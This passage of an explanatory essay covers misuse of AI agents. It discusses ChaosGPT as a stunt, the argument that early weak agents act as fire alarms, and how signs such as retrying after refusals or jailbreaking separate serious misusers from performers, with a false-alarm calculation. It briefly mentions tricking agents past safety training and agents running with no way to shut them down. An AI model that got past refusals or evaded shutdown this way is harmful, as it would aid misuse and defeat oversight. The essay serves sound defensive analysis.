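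Covert misuse of a hosted model may come to light if the provider catches it, as Anthropic did with a 2025 espionage campaign. If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, the misuse may never be discovered.

### Is it better to meet weak agents early?

Some readers on LessWrong feared that harmless failures would teach people to laugh at the danger. In the same month, thezvi argued that it was good for people to be building agents already, because this would help avoid an "agent overhang". If developers improved models for years without connecting them to tools, the first good scaffold might suddenly turn a very strong model into a very strong agent. He would have preferred that nobody build agents at all, but since people were plainly going to, he thought it better to start with weak models. Agents would then grow stronger gradually, and their failures would serve as "fire alarms"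 while mistakes still did little harm.

Such an alarm is useful only if people agree beforehand on what should set it off. thezvi discussed one candidate, an agent that makes a profit by itself on a large scale. He asked sceptics whether that would worry them and, if not, what would. He also suggested putting an agent into an online game with a goal such as collecting gold, to see whether it would try to take over the game world.

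He correctly predicted that programs like AutoGPT would stay severely limited in the short term and would not cause a string of major incidents. He also predicted that by the end of 2023 people would have set agents loose on the internet with no way to control them or shut them down, but there is no public record of that happening. ChaosGPT would have stopped as soon as OpenAI cancelled its API key.

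The argument holds up fairly well for weak agents in general. Because people built them early, METR could measure their progress as it happened, from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. The argument does much less to justify stunts, because researchers could learn little from ChaosGPT's edited videos that a harmless AutoGPT run wouldn't have shown them. Nobody seems to have measured whether the laughter made people complacent.

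### Telling performers from people who mean it

An operator's response to a model's refusal would be more informative than the goal they type. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that malicious users can take another route, which may require hardware and effort, or try to jailbreak the agent by tricking it past its safety training. A performer has little reason to go to much trouble, since a refusal can be funny too. Someone who means it is more likely to try again with more money and a different model.

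The tools an operator gives an agent also suggest whether the operator is serious. A stunt needs little more than a Twitter account and a screen recorder. A serious operator would give the agent access to something that can do damage, pick a particular target, and check whether each step had worked, as the operators of the espionage campaign did. Carrying on when the agent came close to hurting someone would also suggest intent, as would gathering materials or helpers offline.

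By these signs, ChaosGPT's operator looks like a performer. The coverage doesn't describe any attempt to give the agent more dangerous tools or a realistic target.

In most cases, hardly any of this evidence would be public. A provider can see repeated refusals and reworded requests, and a bank can see payments, but neither sees all of it. Innocent people also leave some of the same traces. Security testers try again after a refusal and aim agents at networks, and novelists ask for a villain's plans.

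People who mean it are rare, so false alarms are a large problem. Suppose 10 out of 10 million users mean it, and a test recognises 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag about 10,000 innocent users along with the 10 serious ones, so about 99.9% of those flagged would be innocent. If investigators also required a second sign, equally accurate and independent of the first, about 10 innocent users and 10 serious ones would remain.

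In practice, warning signs are rarely independent, because the same security tester may both try again after a refusal and aim an agent at a network. The most useful evidence is therefore something an innocent person would almost never do, such as directing the agent at a real target without the target owner's permission.
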